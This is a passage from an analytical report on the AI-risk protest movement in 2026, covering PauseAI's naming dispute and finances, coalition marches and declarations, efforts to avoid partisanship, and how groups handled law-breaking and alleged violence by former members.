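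Participants also discussed an essay in which Elmore imagined Nuremberg trials for AI developers after a disaster had turned the public against them. Critics read it as a call to punish people under laws written afterwards. They also worried that safety researchers inside the companies would stop helping campaigners who hoped to prosecute them. A defender replied that societies use courts instead of violence, and wanted prosecutions under existing law, such as the law against reckless endangerment. Elmore went further in her essay, pointing out that the Nuremberg defendants had also argued that there could be no crime without a law.

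A disendorsement reaches people who already follow these quarrels, including most of the likely donors. One commenter thought it might be enough to end PauseAI US, which has three employees. It is much less likely to reach a voter who sees "PauseAI" on a placard. In April 2026 Goldman's article carried "Pause AI" in its headline above a photograph of Elmore. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* called her the founder of PauseAI's "US branch". One LessWrong user had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of things the local American group had done. Cuba added to the confusion by using the comments under the other organisation's funding appeal to invite a possible donor to contact PauseAI US.

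PauseAI's chapter licence doesn't seem to help here. A new chapter accepts the terms in return for the name, but PauseAI US had registered its name about two years before the federation wrote its charter. Yudkowsky said that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change his own group's name, though he didn't endorse all of PauseAI's reasoning. Someone else objected that changing the name would reward the group PauseAI disapproved of. Another proposal was for a funder to broker a swap in which Elmore would give up the name and start a group with a more combative one.

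Of these options, only renaming one of the groups would be visible to a voter looking at a placard. Changing names would be hard for PauseAI because its chapters in more than fifteen countries use the name. It would be easier for PauseAI US, but that group has less reason to want the change.

### PauseAI's money since October 2026

PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in total by mid-2026 and expected to run out of money in October. Da Rui and Fournes asked for $300,000 a year to keep the executive team and two training conferences going. About $1 million would also pay for directors of operations, policy and fundraising, two more regional organisers and new chapters in Asia. With $3.5 million, PauseAI would have five new regional organisers and run its first paid campaigns.

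Soon after the appeal, PauseAI reported a donation that would fund it for about two more months, which moved the deadline to December. Two months cost $50,000 at the minimum budget. If the money ran out, PauseAI planned to return to a volunteer-run structure.

It was still operating in November, when it led the London march. It is unclear whether it has found enough funding for 2027, and Gates's warning at the end of November that grassroots groups needed money within weeks is not encouraging. Relying on volunteers again would probably weaken its control over its message, because somebody has to answer press calls, check leaflets and notice when a chapter drifts from that message.

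PauseAI has asked chapters to raise their own money. Miller said PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year. The global organisation had paid all of it but could continue only until the end of June 2026. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* asked whether this meant raising £25,000 in a month. On a separate fundraising page, PauseAI UK said it had enough money for about three months at its lowest level of spending. The French chapter already pays its own staff, and a director of the Australian chapter said its volunteers would carry on if the global structure stopped for a while.

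Chapters that fund themselves can survive if the central organisation goes bankrupt. They also have less to lose by defying it, so the central organisation would have to rely more on its control of the name and of the accounts, once it has them.

Some of the work costs very little. For 2026 PauseAI tried to raise €21,000, enough to pay ten volunteers €175 a month for a year so that they could work more than a few hours at weekends. Paid executives are harder to fund from small gifts, and large donors may care what a group says. In the discussion of the disendorsement, one commenter claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, had blocked money for PauseAI because the fund would no longer support advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence. The commenter suspected that PauseAI adopted the rule about character for fear of upsetting funders. PauseAI gave different reasons,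 but a group so short of money will find it hard to disprove the commenter's theory.

Small donors would give it more independence. Five thousand people giving $5 a month would cover the $300,000 minimum. That number of donors isn't absurd, since tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in September. But the French chapter, the first to support itself, had only a little over a hundred paying members in mid-2026.

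## Working with groups that have other concerns about AI

PauseAI can stop a chapter that goes off message from using its name, but it has no such power over the other groups on a march. It can only choose its partners and settle beforehand what each is agreeing to. AI-risk groups had little practice at this before 2026 because they had mostly protested alone.

### The London march

On Saturday 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march from OpenAI's London office, through the streets around King's Cross station, to the offices of Meta and Google. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 in its press release. Only Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) gives a much higher number; in it, a volunteer recalls marching with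 "thousands of other people", which is almost certainly wrong.

PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people, so the joint march was perhaps five to ten times as large. It is unclear how much of the growth came from the alliance, because PauseAI's protests were already getting bigger each time, according to Miller. The two groups could estimate how many marchers each recruited by comparing their sign-up lists.

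Each partner brought its own demand. PauseAI wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as a first step to binding international regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle, so PauseAI aimed its demand mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Pull the Plug wanted its binding citizens' assemblies, and a third partner, Assemble, promotes citizens' assemblies in general. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer also named Mad Youth Organise, which campaigns against companies that it says get rich by making people ill.

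The marchers had an even wider range of complaints. Transformer's reporter heard a lot about data centres and their water use. Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres around Britain that weekend, supported the march. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies copy work like theirs, and one had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician suggested a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Other people thought AI was mostly good for making memes, and worried that relying on it would make people worse at thinking.

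Some marchers did worry about extinction. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe. But his main concern was still the scenario in philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, where an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

The speeches were just as mixed. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, and its organising director, Irina Tavera, also warned about autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" each time.

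In the week of the march, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, and OpenAI replaced it as the supplier of AI for the US military's classified systems. Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be talking about this, but the marchers who were asked about it hadn't followed the news. This is decent evidence that the march reached people outside the usual AI safety circles.

### What Miller kept separate

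Before the march, Miller expected some of PauseAI's natural supporters to be uneasy. He wrote that most people in AI safety like the idea of a broad coalition but have misgivings once they have to work with a group that doesn't emphasise existential risk. He had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and easy to work with, but he kept the two brands distinct. PauseAI UK had its own sign-up page and its own demands about slowing frontier AI development.

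The separate page matters most after the march. People who sign up with PauseAI UK can later receive its emails about extinction and invitations to its meetings. Pull the Plug tells its own sign-ups about citizens' assemblies, so the two groups don't have to agree on a joint newsletter. Separate demands also let PauseAI answer for its own position if a partner says something embarrassing. PauseAI's press release described each partner's aims on a separate line, so a journalist could see that they differed.

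A passer-by sees none of this. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer describes a man in his thirties who walked alongside the marchers and asked about her biggest fears. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but those seemed hard to explain to a stranger in the street, so she told him about the energy and water that data centres use. He was a lawyer who uses AI every day and worries about his own job. The conversation was friendly, and he left thinking that society should discuss these questions. But by her account neither of them mentioned extinction, and PauseAI's messaging guidance doesn't apply to her.

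People who attended the same march also came away with opposite impressions of PauseAI, even though the brands were formally kept separate. One attendee complained that its speaker had left out extinction. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, by another attendee, sayyesdono, criticises "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric" from speakers and organisers. Sayyesdono also thought PauseAI seemed to be an equal partner in the event. The two attendees may have been listening to different speeches.

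### Whether the marchers wanted the same thing

Outside Google DeepMind's headquarters, Fournes told the crowd that people with very different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". He and da Rui later made the stronger claim that people in the assembly had reached the demand for a pause on their own. One attendee disputed this claim.

The Extinction Rebellion volunteer's account partly supports Fournes. "We were asking for a pause," she wrote, though her main worries were nature, creativity and who controls the technology. But she wanted a pause "long enough for people to decide together what we are building", while PauseAI wants one that lasts until somebody knows how to build powerful AI safely. If a citizens' assembly met for six months and then voted to let the companies carry on, the pause she wanted would be over, but PauseAI would still be protesting for a longer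 one.

Other marchers were further from PauseAI's position. The musician's licensing scheme would restrict how people use AI, but companies could still train more powerful models for any licensed use. The illustrators might accept payment and a right to refuse. Sayyesdono thought it was futile to call for regulation or ask the companies to act morally, because the economic system rewards them for behaving as they do. Sayyesdono also rejected the talk of AGI as hype and called it the worst possible basis for a popular front.

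These are a handful of about 300 marchers, so they can't show what most of the group believed, but they do show that "slow down" described the day better than "pause", at least in PauseAI's sense of the word. At the next joint event, the organisers could ask everyone what would make them stop marching, because someone who wants a treaty and someone who wants a fair deal for artists may both say "yes" to a pause.

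### Conflationary alliances

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance held together by a word that its members understand differently. Such an alliance survives because nobody insists on a definition. Critch's main example was "consciousness". People agree that it is valuable, but when he asked them what they meant by it, they described quite different things.

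"Pause" can work in the same way. The ambiguity is useful on a march because it lets more people carry the same banner. It becomes a problem when a government makes an offer, because it has to pick one meaning. If ministers announced a six-month pause on new data centres, the water campaigners might celebrate while PauseAI explained that companies could keep training models in existing ones. Ministers would then say, with some justification, that the protesters can't agree on what they want.

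One person who replied to Miller's plans raised this worry and thought the current US administration already showed some of it. Another commenter had a more detailed objection. To see why a pause is necessary, the commenter argued, people have to understand several points:

- AI systems are steadily becoming more capable.
- The companies are deliberately trying to build superintelligence, partly by having AI improve itself.
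- Nobody has a reliable way to control what such a system would want.
- Companies and countries are competing, so slowing down takes international coordination.

These points are hard to get across because listeners tend to picture a better chatbot, when the speaker means something that could outmanoeuvre its opponents. According to the commenter, even people who work at the AI companies do this. Talking about present-day harms that have no connection to the control problem then seems more like a distraction than a help. (Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction don't settle this, because the commenter's concern was the limited time campaigners have to explain something difficult.)

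The objection depends on how drastic the necessary policies are. The commenter's examples were a ban on private individuals owning more than eight GPUs, the chips that run AI, and an agreement with China to pause frontier development. The commenter thinks politicians will adopt such measures only if the people they depend on have a nearly accurate picture of the danger. The commenter would have felt differently about coalitions if a helpful, politically feasible policy already existed and only needed more supporters.

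### Agreeing on the demand but not the reasons

Miller answered that other concerns can add support for a shared policy goal. Many ordinary laws pass this way. A parent who worries about traffic and a shopkeeper who wants more people walking past can both support closing a street to cars, and neither has to persuade the other to share their reasons.

De Simone turns this into a rule for PauseAI US, which admits anyone who accepts its proposed solutions. It is a good rule because the group can apply it without judging anyone's motives. A recruit who joined because of data centres can write to Congress about a pause just as well as one who has read widely about superintelligence. If about half of a group's recruits care more about another issue, as one director estimated in Australia, a test based on their reasons for joining would turn away many people willing to help.

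But the test depends on a precise description of the solution. Nearly everyone described above would have passed if asked only whether they support a pause. A better version would ask whether they would still want an international halt to training more powerful models if the government first protected artists and cleaned up data centres. Some people would say no, but the group would at least know which campaigns they might help with.

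Garrison Lovely's history of the nuclear freeze offers some support for Miller. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg thought most people avoided campaigns against a single weapon because these involved technical arguments and asked one side to act alone. Voters could support her simple proposal without understanding missile accuracy, and according to Lovely it won over radical pacifists, mainstream Democrats, retired admirals, trade unions and people who wanted a balanced budget.

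They did understand what a nuclear bomb does, though, because two had destroyed cities, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. The commenter's objection is therefore stronger for AI than it would have been for the freeze, particularly once a policy requires people to give something up.

Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at Social Change Lab, said that members of the climate movement disagree about a great deal but are held together by the goal of slowing and reversing global heating. She told Transformer that she wasn't sure the groups concerned with AI could find such a goal, and suggested that they meet regularly to look for one. Hollywood writers on strike over AI and villagers opposing a data centre, for example, have no obvious shared goal now.

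Pull the Plug's demand for binding citizens' assemblies caused another disagreement. One reader of Miller's plans thought they would probably be a disaster, because much of the public has been wrong about vaccines, genetically modified food and nuclear power. Someone replied that an assembly pays a small number of people to hear experts and study the details, which seems to produce reasonable policies. If so, an assembly might be one of the better places to explain superintelligence to someone who came because they were worried about jobs. PauseAI would have to accept the risk that members would still vote against a pause after listening carefully.

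Staying away also has a downside. A supporter of a march planned for San Francisco in July 2026 told hesitant AI safety researchers that it would certainly include people who cared mainly about water, and some crude slogans. The supporter argued that researchers could explain their concerns to these people in person, and that if the researchers stayed home, only the cruder messages would remain.

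### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Four days after the London march, the Future of Life Institute published a declaration that groups could support without joining a march. Hardin (2026) announced it for the institute in *Statement of shared principles on AI*. The participants had written it in several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it.

About 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a Marriott hotel in early January, and none of them knew who else would be there until they walked in, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, and supporters of Donald Trump. The secrecy probably helped, because conservatives and progressives alike might have worried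 about explaining the guest list to colleagues if they had seen it in advance.

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists more than 40 organisations as signatories. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. PauseAI and ControlAI also signed, as did individuals as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' federation.

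The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has five main topics, including keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power and making AI companies accountable. A draft preamble describes the signatories as united by the conviction that "artificial intelligence should serve humanity, not the reverse". The draft also mentions childhood, family, faith and national security, which gives conservatives reasons of their own to sign.

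Hardly anyone thinks humanity should serve AI, and some of the more specific principles can mean different things to different signatories. A union might read "Shared Prosperity" as a call for higher wages, for example, while a conservative think tank might read it as a call for more jobs in small towns. The text is public, however, so each organisation can read exactly what it is endorsing, and none has to share a platform with the others afterwards. Signing also takes very little time, which may be why ControlAI could join even though it campaigns only on extinction.

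The declaration's breadth is useful for reaching legislators who might not listen to an AI-risk group. A Republican legislator may not care that PauseAI wants a law, but a letter from the Congress of Christian Leaders is harder to ignore. The signatures show that such a letter is possible, but they don't oblige any signatory to write one.

### The Freeze AI walkout

Irreplaceable, which organised October's walkout, asked partners to support the demand "Freeze AI". Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the group, which launched in August 2026. Irreplaceable says it will win "a say" (public control over AI), "a stake" (a fair share of the economy) and "a slowdown" (a halt to systems that pose existential risks).

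The slowdown is therefore only one of Irreplaceable's aims. Under the timetable in *Our Plan*, the group will first build support from anger about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and the effects on children. It plans to bring labour, climate, consumer and child-safety organisations together in 2027 to write a shared federal agenda, and to have binding rules in force by 2030. It called for a freeze about a year before it expects these partners to agree on a programme.

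By the week of the walkout, Irreplaceable had grown from 18 partners to 22. Besides the nurses' union, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, they included Food & Water Watch, Stop the AI Race and the youth group Voters of Tomorrow. On its walkout page, Irreplaceable addressed both people worried about extinction and people with other concerns, such as nurses. It opened with warnings from AI company staff, including a researcher who thought AI might kill everyone, and then accused the companies of stealing work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities.

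On 20 October people rallied in 50 cities and on college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The crowds were small where reporters counted them. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, some with signs that read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students in New York. There is no reliable national total. Fifty rallies the size of San Francisco's would have drawn about 1,200 people, though a few large campus rallies could have made the total much higher.

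The coverage included a broad range of concerns but was vague about the demand. News 12 quoted students worried about entry-level jobs and about classmates who could no longer write a basic essay, and said the students wanted stronger regulation. KQED reported a demand for a pause so that the public and Congress could set guardrails. Before the event, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) listed jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety as the speakers' expected subjects. The New York report did not mention that Irreplaceable's own page began with human extinction.

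The organisers' wording varied too. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), an invitation to a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a pause until there was a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. That condition is much easier to meet than PauseAI's, since a government can publish a plan in a few months. In Boston the organisers called for a *national* freeze, which is open to the objection that China would carry on. Forsberg avoided this problem in 1980 by asking both superpowers to stop.

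The partners do not seem to have quarrelled openly over any of this, but groups that might otherwise be allies disagree about whom to quote. Irreplaceable put warnings from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei near the top of its page. A month earlier, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future had responded to company leaders' talk of danger with a statement titled *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). It accepted that the danger was real but did not trust the company leaders warning about it. Sayyesdono had complained in London that talk of AGI was a kind of advertising for AI. A campaign could avoid some of this disagreement by quoting people who have left the companies, such as Coxon, whom Irreplaceable also quoted.

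A broad story can also sideline the concern it started with. Huck opened its long article on the movement with Rehman's fear of extinction, but told readers to "Forget killer robots" when it turned to layoffs.

### What each design asks partners to accept

| | London march | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Freeze AI walkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| What partners agree on | A day, a route and a general wish to slow down | A published set of principles | A short demand to freeze AI |
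| What they can still disagree on | Their reasons and their demands | Which laws the principles require | How long a freeze lasts, which countries it covers and what would end it |
| What it asks of supporters | An afternoon | A signature | Leaving class or work |
| Main weakness | The public may notice only the loudest partner | A politician can endorse it and do very little | A government can meet the demand in a way that some partners reject |

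The London design suits groups that want a large turnout but don't trust each other to write a joint text. PauseAI lost very little by using it, because its own demand stayed intact. A declaration suits groups that could never march together, such as Bannon's audience and a teachers' union. The walkout had the clearest slogan of the three, but ambiguity could hurt it most, because its partners all made the same public demand without having agreed on what it meant.

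The partners could reduce that risk by agreeing on one paragraph specifying who must freeze what, for how long, and who decides when the freeze ends. Some of them might refuse to sign, but it is better to discover that before a politician makes an offer. Leicht's alternative, a collection of separate groups that each campaign on one issue, would not need this paragraph but would give up the shared demand.

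### Staying out of party politics

A broad coalition can still end up on one side of American politics. De Simone, who used to work in environmental policy, said that climate change had become polarised in the United States and that "We need to avoid this outcome at all costs." A treaty that only one party supports would almost certainly fail, because the US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote and no party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

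The walkout clearly leaned left. Its partners included the Women's March, Schools Drop ICE, which campaigns against immigration enforcement, and the Sunrise Movement, which *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes as campaigning for a range of "left-coded causes". Irreplaceable quoted two politicians, the Democrat Chris Murphy and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. It also collects donations through ActBlue, the platform that Democratic candidates use. These ties don't make the demand partisan, but a Republican student could reasonably think the walkout was meant for other people.

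Only three of the walkout's 22 partners (Evitable, Public Citizen and UltraViolet) also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. None of the declaration's religious or conservative signatories is a walkout partner. The Future of Life Institute got both sides into one coalition by inviting both from the start. Irreplaceable would find it much harder to add conservatives now, because they would be joining a campaign that already looks left-wing.

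Calling a group nonpartisan does not ensure that others will see it that way. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote that her movement "has always been non-partisan" in the same passage where she invited readers to a march linking climate, racial and migrant justice. Many conservatives would disagree with her about which causes are outside party politics.

Some campaigners have tried separate groups for progressives and conservatives. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported that Guardrails Action had warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. Little more than a week later, Humans First, a conservative-led group that also wants stronger guardrails, released its own platform. Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, described it as an "America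 First AI Policy".

This gives politicians in each party a group to listen to that shares their other views. But the two groups' demands can diverge. Export controls might slow AI development in China, but visa restrictions would do little to make an American superintelligence safer. A Republican Congress could pass both and tell Humans First that it had acted. The two groups would be more useful to supporters of a pause if their platforms included at least one identically worded demand.

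Working on present-day harms doesn't always push a campaign to the left. *The People vs. AI*, a *TIME* article (Chow and Booth, 2026), described a gathering in Virginia of nearly 200 activists, both Republicans and Democrats, who were worried about AI and its data centres. Republicans and Democrats who live next to the same noisy data centre have an obvious reason to cooperate, so local campaigns are a promising place to look for conservative partners. However, neighbours who defeat a data centre may feel that they have finished campaigning.

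Campaigners hope the nuclear freeze shows that a large protest movement can win support from both left and right. In 1980 activists put a freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. Lovely reports that it won 59 per cent of the vote in districts that also chose Ronald Reagan for president, so many people must have voted for both. Later ballots on the freeze covered about a third of the American electorate, and the Catholic bishops became some of the campaign's most important supporters. The campaign began among left-wing peace activists, which is encouraging for Irreplaceable, but its organisers then deliberately sought supporters outside that group.

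Conservatives remember the nuclear freeze campaign less fondly. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, December 2026), an article in the conservative magazine *National Review*, calls those who want to freeze AI the technology's "most dogmatic opponents". Its summary cites the columnist Charles Krauthammer's dismissal of the original freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Irreplaceable uses the 1982 march in New York to inspire its supporters and says that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink", but Reagan's admirers tend to credit him for that. With Republican audiences, it would probably be wiser to explain the policy and leave out the comparison.

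PauseAI US could watch for polarisation by asking Republicans and Democrats the same question about a pause every six months and publishing the answers separately. With 500 people from each party in each survey, a fall in support among Republicans would need to be about six percentage points to be clearly more than chance. The overall average might not show this fall if support among Democrats rose by the same amount.

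## Responding to law-breaking and violence

A member who threatens someone can harm a campaign far more than a partner whose different politics may put off some supporters. The group may have only a few hours to respond, so it helps to decide beforehand which kinds of protest it will defend.

### Where each group draws the line

People worried about AI have marched legally, gone on hunger strike and blocked office doors. Two cases have involved alleged violence. An advocacy group needs a separate policy for each of these kinds of action, even though journalists often cover them in one article.

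PauseAI and PauseAI US allow only lawful protest. PauseAI counts damage to property as violence, and its volunteers may not trespass or stop people from going to work. In a statement that circulated in November 2025 with a WIRED report, PauseAI US said it sometimes turns away signs with images such as blood, because someone might read them as a threat. It also assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear.

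Stop AI accepts breaking the law as long as nobody gets hurt. Its members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters between October 2024 and February 2025. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes the group's defence, a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to people's lives.

In June 2026 a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a Stop AI organiser, of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other offences. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police had told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but the protesters refused. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reported that she began her 14-day sentence in August,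 with about a week left to serve.

Kaufmyn could have stayed out of jail by moving to the pavement, but that would have defeated the purpose of the blockade. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* described her as prepared to serve time if it helped to spread the group's warnings. The prosecutions also gave Stop AI a reason to subpoena Sam Altman as a witness. A member of its defence team served him on stage at a San Francisco theatre, which made national news.

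ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute organise no demonstrations, so they mainly have to respond to what other people do. On the day of the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation "have no place" in the debate (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

A hunger strike breaks no law and is most likely to harm the striker, so a group that forbids only violence and illegal acts would have no rule to apply if a member held one in its name outside an AI company. PauseAI's protest code doesn't mention hunger strikes.

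AI-risk groups also have no say over most of the people who now break the law to protest against AI. In August 2026, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). In November, New York police arrested at least four people who tried to block the entrance to Nasdaq's Times Square building. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, traced that protest to Stop Funding Billionaires, a group worried about workers' pensions and the military use of AI.

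### What expelling Stop AI's founders achieved

Elmore initially worked with Sam Kirchner. On 12 February 2024, PauseAI US held a protest outside OpenAI with No AGI, the name Kirchner then used for his own activities. PauseAI US did most of the organising, and the protest followed its rules. Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter later wanted to block OpenAI's doors, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out".

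The expulsion meant that illegal protests were not held in PauseAI US's name. When police arrested people for the blockade in February 2025, PauseAI US did not have to explain why its volunteers were among them. When OpenAI locked down its offices that November, PauseAI US could simply say that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began, and that Stop AI existed because of the disagreement over illegal protest.

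Expelling the two men didn't stop the blockades. They founded a group that allowed blockades, and Elmore no longer had any influence over the two men. There is no evidence that Kirchner was dangerous in 2024, so it would be unfair to blame Elmore for not seeing him as a danger then. Still, a group that expels people for their tactics should expect them to keep protesting at the same offices.

Journalists also kept writing about the two groups together. WIRED named Stop AI, No AGI and PauseAI in one sentence of its report on the lockdown. Goldman's article five months later covered both groups because the suspect in the Altman case had visited both their online forums.

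Stop AI has since had the same trouble with its own founders. It says it removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. On 19 November 2026, after most of the Ban RSI crowd had left Anthropic's headquarters, police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) called him a co-founder of Stop AI, which he still is despite his removal. More than 100 people had rallied that day, but Mission Local and KQED both put the arrests in their headlines.

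### The expulsion of Sam Kirchner

Accounts of what happened inside Stop AI in November 2025 come almost entirely from members other than Kirchner, who has not publicly given his side. They say Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting on 16 November after an argument about the wording for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, the group's newly elected leader, says Kirchner later demanded access to its money and punched him several times when he refused. According to Hall, Kirchner apologised the next day but said he no longer believed in nonviolence.

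Members called the police that Monday, but nothing came of it. They expelled Kirchner but stayed in touch with him until Thursday evening. On Friday 21 November he missed a court hearing about an earlier blockade, and members found his home unlocked and empty. They then warned the police again and alerted the major American AI companies.

OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after police received a call about a man allegedly making threats near the offices. A recording of police radio included a report that he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. OpenAI's security team told employees that day there was "no indication of active threat activity", WIRED reported, and no attack followed.

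A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest the same day, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. The warrant was for missing the trespassing hearing, so it does not show that he assaulted or threatened anyone, and no court has tested those allegations. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. In July, the Israeli journalist קאהאן (2026) still treated the leading activist's disappearance as a mystery in *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה*, whose headline described activists as preparing for war.

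### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Someone attacked Altman's home in San Francisco with an incendiary device early on 10 April 2026. The device set a gate on fire but hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors allege that he carried out the attack, threatened to burn the headquarters and kill the people inside, and had a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

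The suspect pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, as Rodriguez reported for the Associated Press. He also faces federal charges over the device and the damage. His public defender accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into one that could bring a life sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

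The court heard on 8 July that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of going to trial. His lawyer was not pursuing diversion for the time being, but said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gave 19 August as the date of the preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No court had convicted him by then.

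He had posted on PauseAI's open server and had also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says it answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

| | Stop AI and Kirchner | PauseAI and the suspect | Stop AI and the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| His position | Co-founder | User of an open server for about two years, with no role | Visitor to a public forum |
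| What the group knew | An alleged assault, remarks against nonviolence and then an empty home | 34 messages, one of them ambiguous | One question about violence |
| What it did beforehand | Expelled him, kept him from its funds, told police and AI companies | Warned him about the ambiguous message | Told him he would be banned |
| What it published | His name, its concerns and the steps it had taken | The number of messages, the warning, the later ban and an interrupted deletion | The question and its answer |

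Stop AI had by far the most reason to act, and on the whole it acted well. As far as its account shows, it told the police about its co-founder before anyone outside the group had reported a threat. Naming him publicly would have been cruel if the fears had been unfounded, but it warned people who might have met him.

The public statement was weaker. It ended with an appeal to Kirchner to get in touch, followed by "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had feared that he might attack them. The slogan could have waited, but the appeal is easier to defend because Kirchner had left his phone behind and a public message may have been the only way to reach him.

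PauseAI's conduct before the attack is hard to fault. Afterwards it banned the suspect, and a moderator started to delete his messages, as the group normally does with banned users. Someone stopped the deletion after realising that investigators might need the messages. PauseAI was honest to publish that detail. It could prevent a repeat by saving banned users' messages before deleting them.

The two groups might have learned more about the man by sharing what they knew. A question about violence in one forum and an ambiguous message in another are each weak evidence, but together they would justify talking to the person, for the reason given in the earlier screening calculation. Neither group has said it knew about the man's contact with the other. Routinely sharing the names of awkward newcomers would be intrusive, so the groups should share only the names of people who raise the subject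 of violence.

### Whether talk of extinction radicalises people

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames the movement's rhetoric as well as the attackers. She told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if constant warnings of extinction from prominent people drive someone to "extreme action". She thinks young, anxious followers looking for a purpose can turn to it without anyone calling for violence. She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom". She also thought the lockdown at OpenAI should have been a warning.

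The two cases give her argument some support. The document that police say they found on the Altman suspect was partly about extinction, and friends of Kirchner said he often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. But people in an acute mental health crisis often fix on whatever frightens them, so someone in that state might have become violent over a different subject if AI had not been in the news. Alternatively, the talk of extinction might have led an ill person to carry out an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

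Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want to regulate or pause AI with those that want to destroy technology by force. He said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups, but he also thought it risky to ignore them. He gave the example of the Luddites, who by his account objected to how employers were introducing machines and turned to violence after nobody listened.

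Lubrano and Weiss-Blatt could both be right, since Lubrano is distinguishing groups by what they want and Weiss-Blatt is worried about what individuals do with what they hear. Even if PauseAI is peaceful and its demands are reasonable, a reader could still draw a terrible conclusion from its warnings.

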